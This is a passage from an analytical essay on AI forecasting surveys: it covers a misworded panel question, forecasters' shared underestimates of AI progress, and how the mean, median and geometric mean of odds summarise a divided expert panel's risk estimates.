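A survey can easily confuse what people believe with what they expect others to say, as one question in the panel's first wave shows. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

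In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal points out that the survey asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid" progress. This is different from asking how likely rapid progress is, or how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 20 percent to choose it, because some people will interpret events differently. The survey scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is her average expectation, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 percent. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20 percent, which also differs from the 23 percent she believes.

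Few people probably did this calculation during a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Others probably misread it too, since the report itself confused the versions, and nobody can now tell which version each person answered.

The Institute corrected the wording, and the report now gives 23 percent as the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's future vote because a vote can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that a member who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give useful information about what everyone else will say. The error affected one of 18 questions, and each of the report's main findings has other support.

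These are fair points, but titotal reasonably replies that a member who answers 50 percent may be unsure about AI or may think the panel will choose at random. Asking for both the member's own probability and a prediction of the panel's vote would separate the two. This is much like the advice to keep independent impressions apart from all-things-considered beliefs. The wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence also depends on a future vote by the panel. Members do answer it with a probability, but an answer of 80 percent still combines a belief about AI with a belief about colleagues.

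### When separate panels make the same mistake

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still forecast too low, while the heads of AI companies forecast slightly too high. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

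Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but predicted that models would score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics problems. They reached 94 percent by September. In the first wave of the Institute's panel, the median expert expected 75 percent by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Unless Todd's 94 percent figure refers to an easier set of problems, models passed both forecasts four years early.

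Most of these people never discussed their answers, so conformity in a meeting cannot be the main reason they were wrong in the same direction. They had read the same news, looked at the same charts of past test scores and learned the same rule of thumb, that dramatic change is rare. That rule had worked well for superforecasters on the Good Judgment Project's short-range questions. In the error formula, these common influences are sources of shared bias, which stayed in the tournament's median after the individual mistakes had cancelled out.

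Another panel may not add independent evidence. The same Institute ran the tournament, the adversarial collaboration and the standing panel. Nine of the sceptics in the collaboration were superforecasters who had also been in the tournament, so their low estimates in 2023 are not independent confirmation of the low estimates in 2022.

The way an organiser asks a question can also bias everyone at once. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was less than one in ten million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but organisers cannot measure the effect of the answer format on a panel if everyone answers in percentages.

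Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness. Hadshar reports that the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top five AI experts. This could mean that good judges are less worried, but superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. Whoever best predicted the group's answers would score highest even if all those answers were ten times too low.

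A panellist can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating its danger, and the accuracy check found no link between short-range accuracy and views about risk. But the panels gave higher estimates of risk when they assumed faster progress. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. In wave 9, the experts' estimates were five times as high for rapid progress as for slow. Panellists who have underestimated progress should probably raise their estimates of risk somewhat, if they stand by those answers.

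It is harder to say how far forecasters should raise their estimates. Forecasters whose estimates have been too low for years can overcorrect, and the AI Futures Project's jump to 2027 could be an overdue correction or an overshoot. The climate forecasts suggest that the next shared error may be in the other direction.

### One number for a split panel

When a panel is split, the publisher's choice of how to combine the estimates can matter more than anything the members say. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the mean of all 22 estimates was about 12 percent. The median was 2.2 percent, halfway between the highest estimate from a sceptic (2 percent) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4 percent). The other 20 estimates affected the median only by being above or below those two.

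A simpler panel shows how three common rules for combining estimates can give different results. Suppose six of its 11 members put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and five put it at 20 percent. The mean is (6 × 0.1 + 5 × 20)/11, or 9.1 percent. The median is the sixth number in order, which is 0.1 percent. The geometric mean of odds is the eleventh root of the product of all 11 members' odds, which are about 0.001 for each of the six and 0.25 for each of the five. This gives odds of about 0.0123, or a probability of 1.2 percent.

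The last two columns of this table show what happens if one member changes their mind:

| Rule | Six at 0.1%, five at 20% | One sceptic moves to 20% | One sceptic moves to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.1% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Median | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.35% |

The median jumps by a factor of 200 when a single person changes sides. The geometric mean of odds barely changes in that case, but it falls by more than two-thirds when a sceptic who was already near zero becomes more extreme, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero. This is a practical problem because one sceptic in the collaboration began at one in a billion and some people in the tournament answered zero. Differences between tiny numbers barely affect the mean, which depends almost entirely on how many people are worried and how worried they are.

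Each rule suits a different explanation for the panel's split. If one camp is right and the other wrong, and each member is equally likely to belong to the right one, the chance of a catastrophe is (5/11 × 20) + (6/11 × 0.1) percent, which is the mean. If all 11 are estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. The median protects well against a few careless answers when most of the others are close together. Murphy and colleagues note that it does well in many settings, and they used it for most of their questions. For the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, they used means because the three answers had to add up to 100 percent.

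No rule can recover the split once the separate answers are discarded. A figure of 1.2 percent could come from this panel or from 11 people who all said 1.2 percent, and a government should treat the two differently. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5 percent. If the panel is unanimous, the government has a reason to forgo the precaution. In the divided panel, six members think the precaution is obviously not worth its cost, and five think it obviously is. The government then has good reason to fund research that might show which camp is right, and to take inexpensive steps that keep the precaution available.

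A published spread also shows readers that a minority exists, even when it is too small to move the median. The standing panel's reports often include the spread. A quarter of the experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted less than a tenth. Across the questions where members could express their own uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's uncertainty. A report that gave only the range of their best guesses would omit this individual uncertainty.

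A median can hide a minority view worth knowing about, as it did in Wave 4, in late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 33 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a model from OpenAI reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though that was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part.
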